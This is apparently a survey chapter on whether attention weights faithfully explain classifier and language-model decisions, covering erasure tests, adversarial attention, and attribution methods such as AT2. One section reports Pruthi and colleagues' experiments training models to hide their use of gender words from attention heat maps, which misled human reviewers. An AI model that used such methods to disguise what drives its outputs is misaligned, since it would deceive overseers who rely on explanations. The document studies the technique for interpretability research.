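| Dataset | Both erasures flip | Only top item | Only random item | Neither | Top item's share when exactly one flips | All flips by top item |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo Answers | 0.5 | 8.7 | 1.3 | 89.6 | 87% | 9.2 |
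| IMDB | 2.2 | 12.2 | 1.4 | 84.2 | 90% | 14.4 |
| Amazon | 2.7 | 7.6 | 2.7 | 87.1 | 74% | 10.3 |
| Yelp | 1.5 | 8.9 | 1.9 | 87.7 | 82% | 10.4 |

In the Yahoo row, exactly one of the two erasures flips the decision in 10.0% of texts. In 87% of those texts (8.7% of the total), it is the erasure of the top sentence, so by that measure attention is a good guide to importance. But erasing the top sentence flips only 9.2% of all decisions (the 8.7% plus the 0.5% where both erasures flip the decision), so in more than nine texts out of ten, the model gives the same label without the sentence that attention ranks highest.

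The Amazon results look worse on the first reading and about the same on the second. When erasing only one of the two sentences flips the decision, that sentence is the top-ranked one 74% of the time (7.6 out of 10.3). Erasing the top-ranked sentence flips 10.3% of decisions, and erasing a random one flips 5.4%, more than half as many. This is probably partly because the reviews are short. In a review of about four sentences, the random sentence is drawn from only three, so it is often the one with the second-highest attention weight.

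The 87% and the 9.2% are consistent because the 87% excludes the 89.6% of texts in which neither erasure changes the decision. Those texts do not count against the attention ranking. If the evidence is redundant, as in the forum question with two football sentences, no single erasure can flip the decision. Serrano and Smith offer this as a partial explanation for the 89.6%, but still find that figure surprising in models that usually weight ten or fewer sentences.

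The word-level models seem to do much better. With a recurrent encoder, when erasing only one of the two words, the top word or a random one, flips the decision, it is the top word in 94% to 99% of cases. This is nearly worthless as evidence, because a random word among a hundred or more has almost no weight, so removing it is very unlikely to flip the decision. The lowest share among the 24 models is 61%, in the sentence-level convolutional model for Yahoo Answers.

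### What rescaling does to the verdict

Serrano and Smith rescale the weights to keep the weighted sum from shrinking to a size that the last layer never received in training. The reason is sound, but rescaling can also change the test's result, as in case B of the two-word model. There $h_1 = 0$ has a weight of 0.8, $h_2 = -2$ has a weight of 0.2, and the output is 0.401. Erasing $h_1$ changes the output by 0.282 with rescaling and has no effect without it, while erasing $h_2$ changes the output by 0.099 either way. The component claim therefore holds only with rescaling, which raises $\Delta\mathrm{JS}$ from −0.005 to +0.049.

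The two versions measure different things. Setting the weight of $h_1$ to zero without changing the other weights shows what its content contributed to the sum, which is nothing. Rescaling shows what would happen if $h_1$ had not been in the list and its share had gone to $h_2$. In the original run, $h_1$ took 80% of the weight and so diluted the evidence in $h_2$, which counts in full after rescaling. The presence of $h_1$ does affect the output, but an empty vector is not a reason for the label.

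The direction of the change also matters. The model's label is "negative", since 0.401 is below 0.5. Erasing $h_1$ makes the output more negative, so it cannot flip the decision by itself, while erasing $h_2$ takes the output to the boundary between the labels. Jensen-Shannon divergence counts both changes as effects and ranks $h_1$ first. So whether attention passes on this text depends on both the rescaling and the output measure. Both versions of the erasure take little compute, and anyone who reports a verdict that holds under only one should justify choosing that version.

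### Removing items until the decision flips

To deal with evidence that occurs in several places, Serrano and Smith also erased items cumulatively. They started at the top of a ranking, removed one item after another, and counted how many had to go before the label changed. If the ranking is good, its top items should be the ones on which the decision depends, and the label should change early. Since they could not search for the smallest possible set, they compared four rankings:

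- **Random** order, as a minimum that any useful ranking should beat.
- **Attention**, with the highest weight first.
- **Gradient**, which puts first the items whose weight would raise the probability of the chosen label fastest if one nudged it upwards.
- **Product**, which multiplies each gradient by the attention weight.

The gradient here is with respect to the attention weight and not the representation. If $d$ is the probability of the top class and $c$ is the weighted sum, then

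$$\frac{\partial d}{\partial \alpha_i} = \frac{\partial d}{\partial c} \cdot h_i$$

The right-hand side depends on what $h_i$ contains but does not include $\alpha_i$ as a factor. Multiplying the gradient by the attention weight accounts for both the item's content and its weight, whereas ranking by either one alone leaves out the other.

Suppose a two-class model turns each representation into a single number, its pull towards the label "positive", and chooses that label if the weighted sum of the pulls is above zero.

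| Item | Weight | Pull | Weight × pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.30 | −1 | −0.30 |
| C | 0.20 | 3 | 0.60 |
| D | 0.06 | −3 | −0.18 |
| E | 0.04 | 4 | 0.16 |

The sum is 0.28, so the label is "positive". Rescaling multiplies the remaining sum by a positive number, which cannot change its sign, so we can ignore rescaling and just subtract the products. In attention order, removing A leaves 0.28, removing B leaves 0.58, and removing C leaves −0.02, so the label changes after three removals. In gradient order, removing E leaves 0.12 and removing C leaves −0.48, so the label changes after two. In product order, C is removed first, and the label changes after that one removal.

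When a gradient ranking flips the decision in fewer removals than an attention ranking, attention did not rank the smallest decision-flipping set first. The gradient ranking may not have done so either, and in this example it did not. If a ranking flips the decision after two removals, we know only that the smallest set has at most two items. Serrano and Smith therefore do not treat either of their gradient-based rankings as a gold standard. In the example, the product ranking always finds the smallest set, because each removal subtracts one product from the total, so removing the largest products first crosses zero in the fewest removals. With five or ten classes this is not guaranteed, since an item may support the chosen label against one alternative but not against another.

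In the trained models, ranking by attention often flipped the decision sooner than random order, so the weights contain some information about importance. But in the models with encoders, attention often did far worse than both gradient-based rankings. The gradient ranking found a smaller flipping set than attention for more than half of the test texts in 10 of the 16 models with encoders. In all 16, it found the smaller set on at least 1.6 times as many texts as attention did. Both figures can hold because the rankings sometimes tie. For example, if the gradient ranking does better on 40% of texts, attention does better on 25% and the rest are ties, the gradient ranking does better on fewer than half of the texts but still on 1.6 times as many as attention.

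These comparisons leave out texts with a single item, which can have only one order, and texts whose label never changed. If the label was still the same with one item left, Serrano and Smith removed that item too and gave the final layer a vector of zeros. The model still assigns a label to this vector, and if that is the original label, the last removal cannot flip it under any ranking. A flip at this step is weak evidence because it depends on an arbitrary choice of vector.

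Serrano also compared the total attention weight removed under each ranking by the time the decision flipped, because counting items could exaggerate the differences between rankings. The rankings might agree on the few items with large weights and differ only among items whose weights are too small to tell apart on a heat map. In that case, the totals would be almost equal. In most of the models, however, the totals for the gradient-based rankings were often lower by about 0.25 or more. Removing items in gradient-based order flipped the decision sooner, even though it meant skipping items with large attention weights and removing others with much smaller ones.

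Serrano and Smith repeated the single-item test with the top item of each alternative ranking. Removing the gradient's top item flipped fewer decisions than removing attention's in 14 of the 24 models. In the word-level IMDB model without an encoder, the gradient's top item flipped 11.4% of decisions, attention's 27.9% and their product's 36.8%. The gradient ranking must therefore have gained its advantage mainly on texts where both rankings needed several removals. The product's top item flipped more decisions than attention's in all 24 models, but the difference was sometimes small, as in the sentence-level recurrent model for Yahoo Answers (10.8% against 9.2%). The low figure for attention in that model does not show that attention usually picked the wrong sentence, because most of these texts may have had no single sentence whose removal could flip the decision.

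The cumulative test can be unfair to attention, depending on how importance is defined. In the invented example, erasing item B alone and rescaling moves the sum from 0.28 to 0.83, the second-largest change among the five items, so B's attention weight of 0.30, also the second highest, seems about right. But B is evidence against the label, so erasing it moves the model further from a flip and uses up a step for the attention ranking. A ranking that is right about how much each item matters can therefore lose because it places strong counter-evidence near the top. Serrano and Smith acknowledge that importance could be defined as influence towards any class, and that their test does not cover this definition. Someone who presents a heat map as the reasons *for* the label cannot use this defence, because the map does not distinguish evidence for the label from evidence against it.

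For some of the models, none of the rankings gave short explanations. In several of these models, the median fraction of items that had to be removed to change the label was 1 or very close to it. The most striking case is the word-level recurrent models, which typically weight hundreds of words. Softmax usually gives large weights to a few of these words and tiny weights to the rest. Removing the few with large weights often left the label unchanged until many words with tiny weights were removed too, so the large weights were often not the concise explanation they appeared to be. Serrano and Smith add that even a provably smallest set would be of little use if it contained hundreds of words, because nobody can consider that many at once.

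### The effect of the encoder

Serrano and Smith suspected that decisions flipped late because recurrent encoders can copy a signal from a few informative words into the representations of many others. If so, decisions should flip sooner when the encoder mixes less information between words. In the word-level models, decisions flipped much sooner with convolutional encoders than with recurrent ones, and sooner still without an encoder.

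The single-item tests have exact figures for all the models. The table gives the percentage of decisions that flipped when the item with the most attention was erased, calculated from Serrano and Smith's tables.

| Items and encoder | Yahoo Answers | IMDB | Amazon | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words, recurrent | 9.3 | 14.6 | 7.9 | 8.3 |
| Words, convolutional | 7.2 | 17.5 | 8.1 | 12.9 |
| Words, no encoder | 6.5 | 27.9 | 27.3 | 15.5 |
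| Sentences, recurrent | 9.2 | 14.4 | 10.3 | 10.4 |
| Sentences, convolutional | 4.5 | 18.1 | 17.5 | 14.4 |
| Sentences, no encoder | 20.7 | 41.4 | 39.6 | 26.4 |

On the three review datasets, the percentage is higher for models with convolutional encoders than for those with recurrent ones, and highest for models with no encoder. Yahoo Answers does not fit this pattern at the word level. Serrano and Smith suggest that the Yahoo models can be more certain of their decisions because words such as "basketball" indicate a topic much more clearly than "like" or "love" indicates a rating of 8 instead of 9. In the cumulative test, the difference between recurrent and convolutional encoders was much smaller for sentences than for words. This makes sense because a convolution over a sentence and its two neighbours on each side covers five sentences, more than the average Amazon review contains.

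Models without an encoder also seem to make more fragile decisions, so less mixing is probably not the whole explanation. In the sentence-level Amazon model, erasing a random sentence flips 19.8% of decisions without an encoder and 5.4% with a recurrent one. Random order also did better without an encoder in most of the cumulative tests. If a model's decisions flip easily, they will flip early even when its attention ranking is mediocre. Comparing rankings within the same model avoids this problem. In models without an encoder, attention did about as well as gradients or better, although the product ranking was still often faster. Attention thus lost much of its disadvantage when each representation contained only its own word.

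Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, separated the two explanations better by keeping the recurrent encoder and changing what it learned. They measured how similar the representations in a text are by averaging the cosines between each vector and the mean of all the vectors. This average, which they call conicity, is 1 if all the vectors point the same way. For ordinary recurrent encoders, it ranged from 0.43 to 0.77 across datasets. On IMDB reviews it was 0.69, whereas vectors with random directions would have scored 0.08.

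Similar representations explain both why single erasures have small effects and why the flips come late. Removing a hundred similar vectors barely changes the average of the rest.

Mohankumar and colleagues then trained the same kind of encoder with a penalty on conicity. On IMDB, conicity fell from 0.69 to 0.08, while accuracy fell only from 89.5% to 88.5%. When they repeated the cumulative test on these models, removing items in order of attention flipped decisions much sooner. The encoder still had access to the entire text, so the late flips in ordinary models seem to come from the similarity of their representations rather than from recurrence itself.

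Mohankumar and colleagues conclude that attention in their models is a faithful explanation, but their test doesn't fully support this because it compared attention only with random order. A gradient-based ranking might still have found smaller sets that flip the decision. How quickly decisions flip also depends on the task. In question answering, even the ordinary models flipped quickly, because their attention fell on the words of the answer, which the model needed to give the answer. Flips came late when the task was to decide whether two questions mean the same, which Mohankumar and colleagues consider natural because that task requires reading the whole sentence.

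Their results also show attention falling on words that cannot matter much. On Yelp, the ordinary models put 28.6% of their attention on punctuation, which made up 11.0% of the tokens. With the penalty, the share fell to 3.1%. A plausible reason for the ordinary models' high share is that the representation at a full stop had come to summarize the text around it. High attention to that representation could then correctly reflect what the layer uses but mislead readers about the importance of the full stop itself.

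### From classifiers to language models

Serrano and Smith's results cover only the top class and final attention layer of classifiers. They do not show whether attention weights rank inputs correctly in the lower layers of a large model, or in a model that writes text. This matters in practice because some methods save memory in language models by keeping only the tokens that have received the most attention so far. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) points out that these methods assume attention tracks causal importance.

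Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, ran a comparable test on four language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, including Mistral-7B and LLaMA-3.1-8B. They measured perplexity instead of decision flips. Perplexity rises as a model's predictions of a text get worse. They ranked the tokens separately for every head in every layer, set the transformed vectors of the top-ranked tokens to zero, and let the effects carry into later layers. If a ranking reflects importance, removing the top-ranked tokens should raise perplexity a lot, and removing the bottom-ranked ones should raise it very little.

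They compared raw attention with rankings that add information about the vectors themselves. Their own measure gives token $j$ the following contribution to a layer's output $o_i$ at position $i$:

$$c_{ij} = \alpha_{ij}\,\frac{\lVert \tilde v_j\rVert}{\lVert o_i\rVert}\,\cos(o_i, \tilde v_j)$$

Here $\tilde v_j$ is the token's representation after the head has transformed it. The formula multiplies the attention weight by the vector's relative length and by how closely its direction matches the output's. A token whose vector points away from the output gets a negative contribution. The formula resembles the product ranking, but it measures contributions to the layer's own output instead of to the chosen label.

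Raw attention was the worst of the four rankings in every task. Multiplying the weights by vector length improved the ranking, and accounting for direction improved it further. The full measure beat the others for every model and at every removal rate. As with the classifiers, this shows that attention is not the best ranking, but it doesn't show that the full measure is. The test also sets vectors to zero without rescaling the weights, so it measures what a vector's content contributed, not what would happen if its weight went to other tokens.

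In language models, that choice matters most for attention sinks, which are tokens, often the first in a text, that receive a large share of the attention while adding little to the output. They resemble $h_1$ in case B, which held 80% of the weight and contained nothing. Cunningham and Muça Cirone excluded sinks from removal in their main comparison because deleting them would have distorted it. In a separate analysis, they argue that sinks not only absorb spare attention but also work against the direction of the other tokens, which suppresses weak information that would otherwise build up. If they are right, a high weight on a sink does reflect an effect on the output, but it would be wrong to take the weight as a sign that the first token's content mattered.

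## Testing whether attention explains the whole decision

Serrano and Smith erased items after the encoder had finished, so their results cannot show whether a heat map picks out the right words. Jain and Wallace asked about the words themselves, using models that classified texts, answered questions about a passage, or judged whether one sentence follows from another. They argued that if attention explains a model's output, the weights should agree with other measures of how much each word matters, and different weights should produce different outputs.

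### Agreement with the importance of words

For each text, Jain and Wallace ranked the words by attention weight and compared that ranking with two others. The leave-one-out ranking orders words by how much the model's output changes when each is deleted, measured by total variation distance. The gradient ranking uses what amounts to the absolute value of gradient × input, with the attention weights held at their original values. Jain and Wallace measured agreement between rankings by Kendall's $\tau$. If there are no ties, a $\tau$ of 0.4 means that two rankings put 70% of all pairs of words in the same order.

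They ran the comparison on recurrent encoders and on a much simpler "averaging" encoder, which transforms each word's vector separately, so that only the attention layer combines them. The table gives mean agreement for five of their datasets. Where two figures appear, they are for the two classes.

| Dataset | Gradient, recurrent encoder | Gradient, averaging encoder | Leave-one-out, recurrent encoder |
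|---|---|---|---|
| 20News (baseball or hockey) | 0.08, 0.13 | 0.65, 0.66 | 0.05, 0.14 |
| IMDB film reviews | 0.37, 0.37 | 0.65, 0.66 | 0.30, 0.31 |
| Diabetes (hospital records) | 0.47, 0.38 | 0.68, 0.68 | 0.44, 0.38 |
| CNN (questions about news) | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| bAbI 2 (questions about short stories) | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.11 |

Across all the datasets, mean agreement with gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 for recurrent encoders and from 0.48 to 0.84 for averaging encoders. The rows shown here include those extremes.

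Jain and Wallace suspect that the recurrent encoder weakens the link between attention weights and individual words because it mixes information across words. With an averaging encoder, each weight belongs to a single word. Meister and colleagues later found that attention in recurrent classifiers tracked representations better than it tracked words, which fits this explanation.

Part of the gap in the gradient columns comes from how gradients are calculated, though. In an averaging model with fixed weights, a word's gradient has the word's own attention weight as a factor, as a representation's gradient does, so some agreement between attention and gradients is built in. In a recurrent model, the gradient adds up the word's effects through many positions, each with a different weight. Leave-one-out has no built-in agreement with attention, because the model computes new weights after each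 deletion. Averaging encoders still scored about 0.375 higher on average by that measure, so the gap is not just an artefact. The figure of 0.84 is less informative than it seems, because non-recurrent models did markedly worse at question answering than recurrent ones. On the classification datasets, the averaging encoders scored between 0.65 and 0.81.

Kendall's $\tau$ is a harsh measure here because it counts every pair of words equally, and most words in a review matter so little that their order is noise. An average IMDB review of 179 words has 15,931 pairs, of which only 880 (5.5%) involve any of the top five words, the ones that a reader of a heat map would notice. Jain and Wallace acknowledge this but reply that noise should lower the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out just as much. Those two measures nevertheless agreed with each other better than attention agreed with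 leave-one-out on every dataset except SNLI, the sentence-pair task, by more than 0.2 on average. Jain and Wallace concede that attention might still agree well on the top few words, and that nobody has a principled answer to how high the correlation should be.

### Changing the weights and keeping the output

To test the other requirement, Jain and Wallace substituted new attention weights in a trained model and changed nothing else. In the permutation test, they shuffled a text's weights among its words 100 times and took the median change in the output. In many texts the output changed little, even though one word had held a large share of the attention and a reader of the heat map would have credited the prediction to a few words.

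The adversarial search looks for the most misleading heat map possible. For a text with weights $\hat\alpha$, it seeks new weights $\alpha$ that

$$\text{maximise } \mathrm{JSD}(\alpha, \hat\alpha) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{TVD}\big(\hat y(\alpha), \hat y(\hat\alpha)\big) \le \epsilon$$

The limit $\epsilon$ on the change in output was 0.01 for classification and 0.05 for question answering. The full version searches for several sets of weights at once and also favors sets that differ from one another. The divergence reaches its maximum of 0.69 when no word has weight in both sets. For many texts, the search came close to this maximum.

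In the review that contains "what a waste of time", the original attention weights highlight "waste". The search found other weights that highlight "was" but still give an output of 0.01. Shuffling this review's weights changed the output by a median of 0.006. Jain and Wallace argue that "waste" and "was" cannot both be responsible for the prediction, so highlighting either one is misleading.

Such weights can exist because the output of a two-class model depends on the weighted average of one score per representation. An output of 0.01 corresponds to an average of about −4.6, and any average below about −3.9 gives an output within 0.01 of that. So if the representation at "was" has a score of −4.5, the search can give it all the weight. Across all possible shuffles, each word's average weight is the same, so the weighted sum averages out to the plain mean of the representations. If the model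 would be confident given that mean, most shuffles will not change its output much. Mohankumar and colleagues found that recurrent encoders tend to produce similar representations within a text, which makes both results more likely.

The results differed on the Diabetes dataset, where models predict whether a hospital discharge summary has the code for diabetes. For positive predictions, shuffling the attention weights changed the output a lot, and the search could not find very different weights that preserved it. For negative predictions, the search did find such weights. Jain and Wallace think that a few words are near-certain signs of diabetes, so a positive prediction collapses if attention moves away from them. A negative prediction rests on the absence of those words, which a heat map can't highlight, so the weights could be almost anything. Jain and Wallace call the positive cases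 an exception to the rule, but these cases show that the requirement can be met.

### What the substitution tests leave out

Leave-one-out runs the whole model on a changed text. The permutation test and the adversarial search keep the text and the encoder's representations fixed and intervene only at the attention layer, as Serrano and Smith did. Jain and Wallace nevertheless draw a conclusion about words from these two tests.

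In the example, a recurrent encoder could easily have copied the meaning of "waste" into the representation at "was". Both representations would then carry the same evidence, so the attention layer could use either, and "waste" would be the responsible word in both cases. A heat map highlighting "was" would therefore point to the wrong word, even though one highlighting "waste" would be correct. Deleting "waste" from the review and rerunning the model would be a more direct check.

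The two-word model for "dreadful film" shows that attention can pass these tests when its heat map is misleading and fail them when the heat map is correct. In case A, the weights are 0.2 and 0.8 and the output is 0.168. Swapping them gives case B, with an output of 0.401, so attention satisfies the requirement that different weights give different outputs. But the heat map in case A highlights "film", which has no effect. If the encoder instead copies the −2 from "dreadful" to both positions, every set of weights gives an output of 0.119. Attention then fails the requirement, even if the heat map correctly places nearly all the weight on "dreadful".

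"Holistic" is therefore a poor description of the whole study. It fits the question, which covers the path from words to output, and the comparison with leave-one-out, which is the only test that directly checks a ranking of words against the behaviour of the whole model. It partly fits the gradient comparison, which includes the encoder but treats the attention weights as constants. The substitution tests are useful, but they show only how much freedom one layer has, given the encoder's output.

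### Attention as part of a trained model

Wiegreffe and Pinter found the correlation results convincing and disputed only the substituted weights. Jain and Wallace searched for these weights separately for each text, whereas a trained model computes its weights for every text with the same parameters. They never showed that any model would produce the weights they found. An average IMDB review has 179 weights, and a two-class model's output is only one number, so it is no surprise that a search finds other weights that preserve the output.

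Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests of their own, using recurrent models and six of the two-class datasets.

Wiegreffe and Pinter first tested whether each task needs attention at all. They trained models whose attention weights were always uniform and compared their F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and have a maximum of 1, with those of ordinary attention models. The score fell from 0.775 to 0.706 on Diabetes, from 0.938 to 0.899 on Anemia (another set of hospital records), and from 0.902 to 0.879 on IMDb. It barely changed on SST, a set of sentences from film reviews (0.831 to 0.822), or on the news datasets AG News (0.964 to 0.960) and 20News (0.942 to 0.934). They concluded that the news datasets can't be used to settle the debate, since "attention is not explanation if you don't need it", and kept SST as a borderline case. 20News also gave Jain and Wallace their lowest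 correlations, so some of the strongest evidence against attention comes from a task that barely requires it. However, a model with uniform weights is a different model, so its success does not prove that the original made no use of its attention weights.

As a baseline for the adversarial results, Wiegreffe and Pinter next trained the same design from eight random starting points and compared the resulting attention weights. On SST, the weights were surprisingly stable. On Diabetes, the weights for negative texts already varied a good deal between ordinary training runs, so the very different weights from the adversarial search are less impressive there. Equally good models can give the same text different attention weights, but each set of weights could still be faithful to its own model, so this variation is not necessarily evidence against attention as an explanation.

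In another test, Wiegreffe and Pinter examined whether the attention weights carry information about individual words. They replaced the recurrent encoder with a simple network that processes each word without its neighbours, and imposed fixed attention weights on it during training and testing. If weights from the recurrent model help this network, they must contain useful information about which words matter. The table gives F1 scores.

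| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Taken from the recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Taken from an adversarially trained model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple network performed better with attention weights from the recurrent model than with weights it learned itself on all four datasets, though only slightly on SST. This is evidence that trained attention is not arbitrary. It does not show that attention is faithful, because the test measures how useful the weights are to another model. The recurrent model also read the whole text before setting the weights, so they may carry some context that the simple network cannot see.

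The last row comes from the fourth test, which repairs the adversarial search. Instead of searching text by text, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a whole new model $a$ to imitate the outputs of the original model $b$ while moving its attention away:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{TVD}(\hat y_a, \hat y_b) - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

KL also measures the difference between two distributions, and a larger $\lambda$ pushes the attention weights to differ more. Each resulting adversary is a real model that applies one set of parameters to every text. The next table lists the most accurate adversaries whose attention weights differed from the original's by an average Jensen-Shannon divergence of at least 0.4.

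| Dataset | F1, original | F1, adversary | Average change in output | Average divergence of weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0.015 | 0.409 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.942 | 0.017 | 0.481 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.823 | 0.036 | 0.514 |
| IMDb | 0.902 | 0.906 | 0.014 | 0.405 |

The changes in output are small. On IMDb, a model trained only to imitate the original, with no pressure to change its attention, differed from it by 0.011, so moving the attention added only 0.003 to the difference. This shows that adversarial models exist, which supports Jain and Wallace. But making the attention diverge further lowered performance on some datasets. On Diabetes, raising the divergence to 0.646 cut the F1 score to 0.690. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that the search text by text had made attention look considerably easier to manipulate than it is. For an IMDb review that begins "brilliant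 and moving performances", that search moved all the weight to one arbitrary word, while the trained adversary still had several words above 0.1.

The adversaries' weights were also mostly poor guides for the simple network, as the last row of the earlier table shows. Anemia was an exception, which Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute to its many positive examples and to a handful of telltale words that the adversary could not avoid as thoroughly.

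The two sides still disagree about whether a heat map must be the only one that fits the output to be faithful. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept, however, that their own adversarial models should worry anyone who wants "one true, faithful interpretation" of how a model links inputs to outputs. The same question about uniqueness arises for circuits in language models. The dispute doesn't affect the more damaging result for heat maps over words, which is that attention in recurrent models agreed only weakly with the effects of removing words.

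### Models trained to hide the words they use

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, asked whether someone could train a model to use certain words while its heat map suggests otherwise. They added a penalty to the ordinary training objective:

$$\mathcal{R} = -\lambda \log(1 - A)$$

where $A$ is the total attention on a list of forbidden words. With $\lambda = 1$, the penalty is 4.6 when these words have 99% of the attention and 0.01 when they have 1%. Nothing in it stops the model from using the words.

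Pruthi and colleagues built the tasks so that a model needs the forbidden words to do well. In one, they labelled biographies as male or female only by their pronouns, and made the pronouns the forbidden words. A model that gets every label right must have used them. In another, models had to tell surgeons from other physicians, in data with far more male surgeons and female physicians than female surgeons and male physicians. The table gives results for $\lambda = 0.1$. For BERT, an early Transformer, it shows the attention head with the most weight on the forbidden words.

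| Task and model | Accuracy without the words | Accuracy, ordinary training | Attention on the words | Accuracy, with penalty | Attention on the words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, no encoder | 66.8% | 100% | 99.2% | 99.4% | 3.4% |
| Gender, recurrent | 63.3% | 100% | 96.8% | 100% | under 0.000001% |
| Gender, BERT | 72.8% | 100% | 99.7% | 99.9% | under 0.001% |
| Occupation, recurrent | 93.3% | 96.4% | 50.3% | 96.4% | 0.08% |

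The penalty removed nearly all the attention to the forbidden words while barely reducing accuracy. But when the forbidden words were an entire film review, followed by an irrelevant sentence from Wikipedia, the recurrent model's accuracy fell from 76.9% to 60.6%. BERT's accuracy stayed above 90% on the same task.

Pruthi and colleagues then set the remaining attention on the pronouns to zero, to find out how the gender models still used them. The recurrent model was still right more than 99% of the time, because its encoder had moved the information to neighbouring positions before the attention layer ran. The model without an encoder dropped to about 50%, so it still depended on the pronouns directly. Training had made the pronouns' vectors so much longer that even a small attention weight on them could dominate the weighted sum.

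In the recurrent model, positions with almost no weight had almost no effect, as the component claim requires, but the heat map was completely wrong about the words. In the model without an encoder, a representation with a tiny weight had a huge effect, so the component claim failed too. Testing only the attention layer would have found the failure in the second model but missed the one in the first.

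Pruthi and colleagues tested models that copy, reorder and translate sequences as well as classifiers. On sequence reversal, an ordinary model put 94.1% of its attention on the correct input word and got every output word right. Training with a penalty on that attention ($\lambda = 1$) reduced it to 0.01%, and accuracy was still 99.8%. A model with no attention reached 84.1%. Quality fell more in English-to-German translation. As attention on the matching words dropped from 20.6% to 1.1%, the BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, dropped from 24.4 to 20.6.

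People were easy to mislead. Pruthi and colleagues showed three graduate students heat maps from the occupation models, 50 for each of three training methods, and asked whether gender had influenced each prediction. They also asked the students to rate overall, from 1 to 4, how well the highlighted words captured what drove the predictions.

| Training method | Predictions judged to be influenced by gender | Trust rating |
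|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66% | 3.00 |
| Adversary from Wiegreffe and Pinter | 0% | 1.00 |
| Penalty on gender words | 0% | 2.67 |

All three models relied on gender and were about 96% accurate. The adversary looked suspicious because it usually put all its attention on one uninformative word. The heat maps from the model trained with the penalty still highlighted sensible words such as "medicine", and the students trusted them almost as much as the originals. Three students are too few to estimate how often others would be fooled. The models' reliance on gender was also modest in this task, adding about three percentage points of accuracy.

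Nobody trains an ordinary model with such a penalty, so the experiment does not show that ordinary heat maps hide anything. But a regulator cannot accept a heat map as evidence when the company supplying it controlled the training. Pruthi and colleagues make the more general point that any insight from attention depends on knowing the model's training objective.

### Predicting the effect of removal in language models

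Explaining a modern language model's answer by attention requires combining the weights of many heads in many layers, usually by averaging them. *AttnTrace* (2025), which introduces a method for tracing an output back to the texts in a long prompt, tested averaging as a baseline. It scored each text by the average attention between its tokens and the answer's tokens, and reports that the performance was "sub-optimal".

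Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, keep the weights of different heads separate and learn how much to rely on each. Their method, called AT2, gives a part $s$ of the prompt the score

$$\mathrm{score}(s) = \sum_{\ell}\sum_{h} \theta_{\ell h}\, A_{\ell h}(s)$$

where $A_{\ell h}(s)$ is the attention that head $h$ in layer $\ell$ places on $s$, averaged over the tokens of the answer. The coefficient $\theta_{\ell h}$ is the same for every prompt. A head whose weights say nothing about influence should end up with a coefficient near zero.

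The coefficients come from experiments with removal:

1. Take an example and have the model generate an answer.
2. Choose a random half of the prompt's tokens, on average, and block all attention to them in every layer and head.
3. Record the new probability of the original answer.
4. Repeat this 32 times for each of 2,000 examples.
5. Fit the coefficients so that the scores of the remaining tokens, added together, predict how probable the answer still is.

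This takes about 64,000 runs of the model but only has to be done once. Scoring a new answer then takes less than half the time of a single run. The main alternative fits a separate set of scores to each answer and needs at least 32 extra runs per answer to do as well.

Removing random halves of the input also helps when evidence is redundant. Leave-one-out gives both football sentences in the forum question a score of zero, because either one is enough for the label. If each sentence is instead removed at random half the time, the label always stays the same when the first football sentence is present, and stays the same half the time when it is absent. A linear fit therefore gives each football sentence a score of 0.5.

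Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on question answering and summarisation with Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini. They also tested it on a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model, tracing its final answers back to its written reasoning. Using 400 examples from each dataset, they measured how far the log-probability of the answer fell when they removed the five highest-scoring parts. They also measured the rank correlation between predicted and actual probabilities over many random removals. AT2 consistently beat both averaged attention and a gradient-based method, and did about as well as the alternative that fits each answer separately. Averaged attention was quite inaccurate for Phi-3.5-mini, but AT2 was not. Coefficients learned from a general set of instructions worked about as well as ones learned from the task itself.

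In one of their examples, Phi-3.5-mini is given a report of an American football game and asked for the length of a kicker's shortest field goal. It answers that he made field goals of 27, 21 and 25 yards. One head in layer 19 places high weights on exactly those numbers, while two others attend to parts of the report that seem unrelated. Averaging the heads gives the highest score to an apparently arbitrary token.

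These results support a claim about the whole decision because they are judged against what the complete model does when part of its input is removed. In effect, AT2 meets the requirement that attention should agree with the importance of words by learning how to combine the attention weights. Because the results are about this learned combination, they do not show that a heat map from any single head is faithful. They also do not support the component claim, since a head can have a large coefficient because it tends to attend to the important words, even if its own output contributes nothing to the answer.

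Cohen-Wang and colleagues acknowledge another limitation, which is that AT2 adds up separate scores and so misses effects that depend on how words combine. They also note that attention helps produce the model's whole distribution over next tokens, not just the token it picks. If a model gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4, it probably attends to the evidence for both, so the explanation of "cat" will include some evidence for "dog". The experiments with hidden words imply a further limit. If training had removed every head's attention to a word that the model still used, no coefficients could recover that word, although a comparison with actual removals would reveal the error.

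That comparison is only as reliable as removal. In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) study four other methods that score the passages in a prompt, and point to a problem that removal cannot detect. Suppose a prompt includes documentation that correctly says a command works in an old version of a programming library, and the model already knew this from training. Removing the passage changes nothing, so the passage gets a low score even though it supports the answer.

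To control what the models knew, Trinh and colleagues fine-tuned them on a set of cybersecurity documents. They asked the models questions with six passages each, three from those documents and three from documents the models had never seen. For each method, they scored how closely its rankings of the passages before and after fine-tuning agreed, giving more weight to the top ranks. Identical rankings would score 1. The scores were between 0.34 and 0.56.

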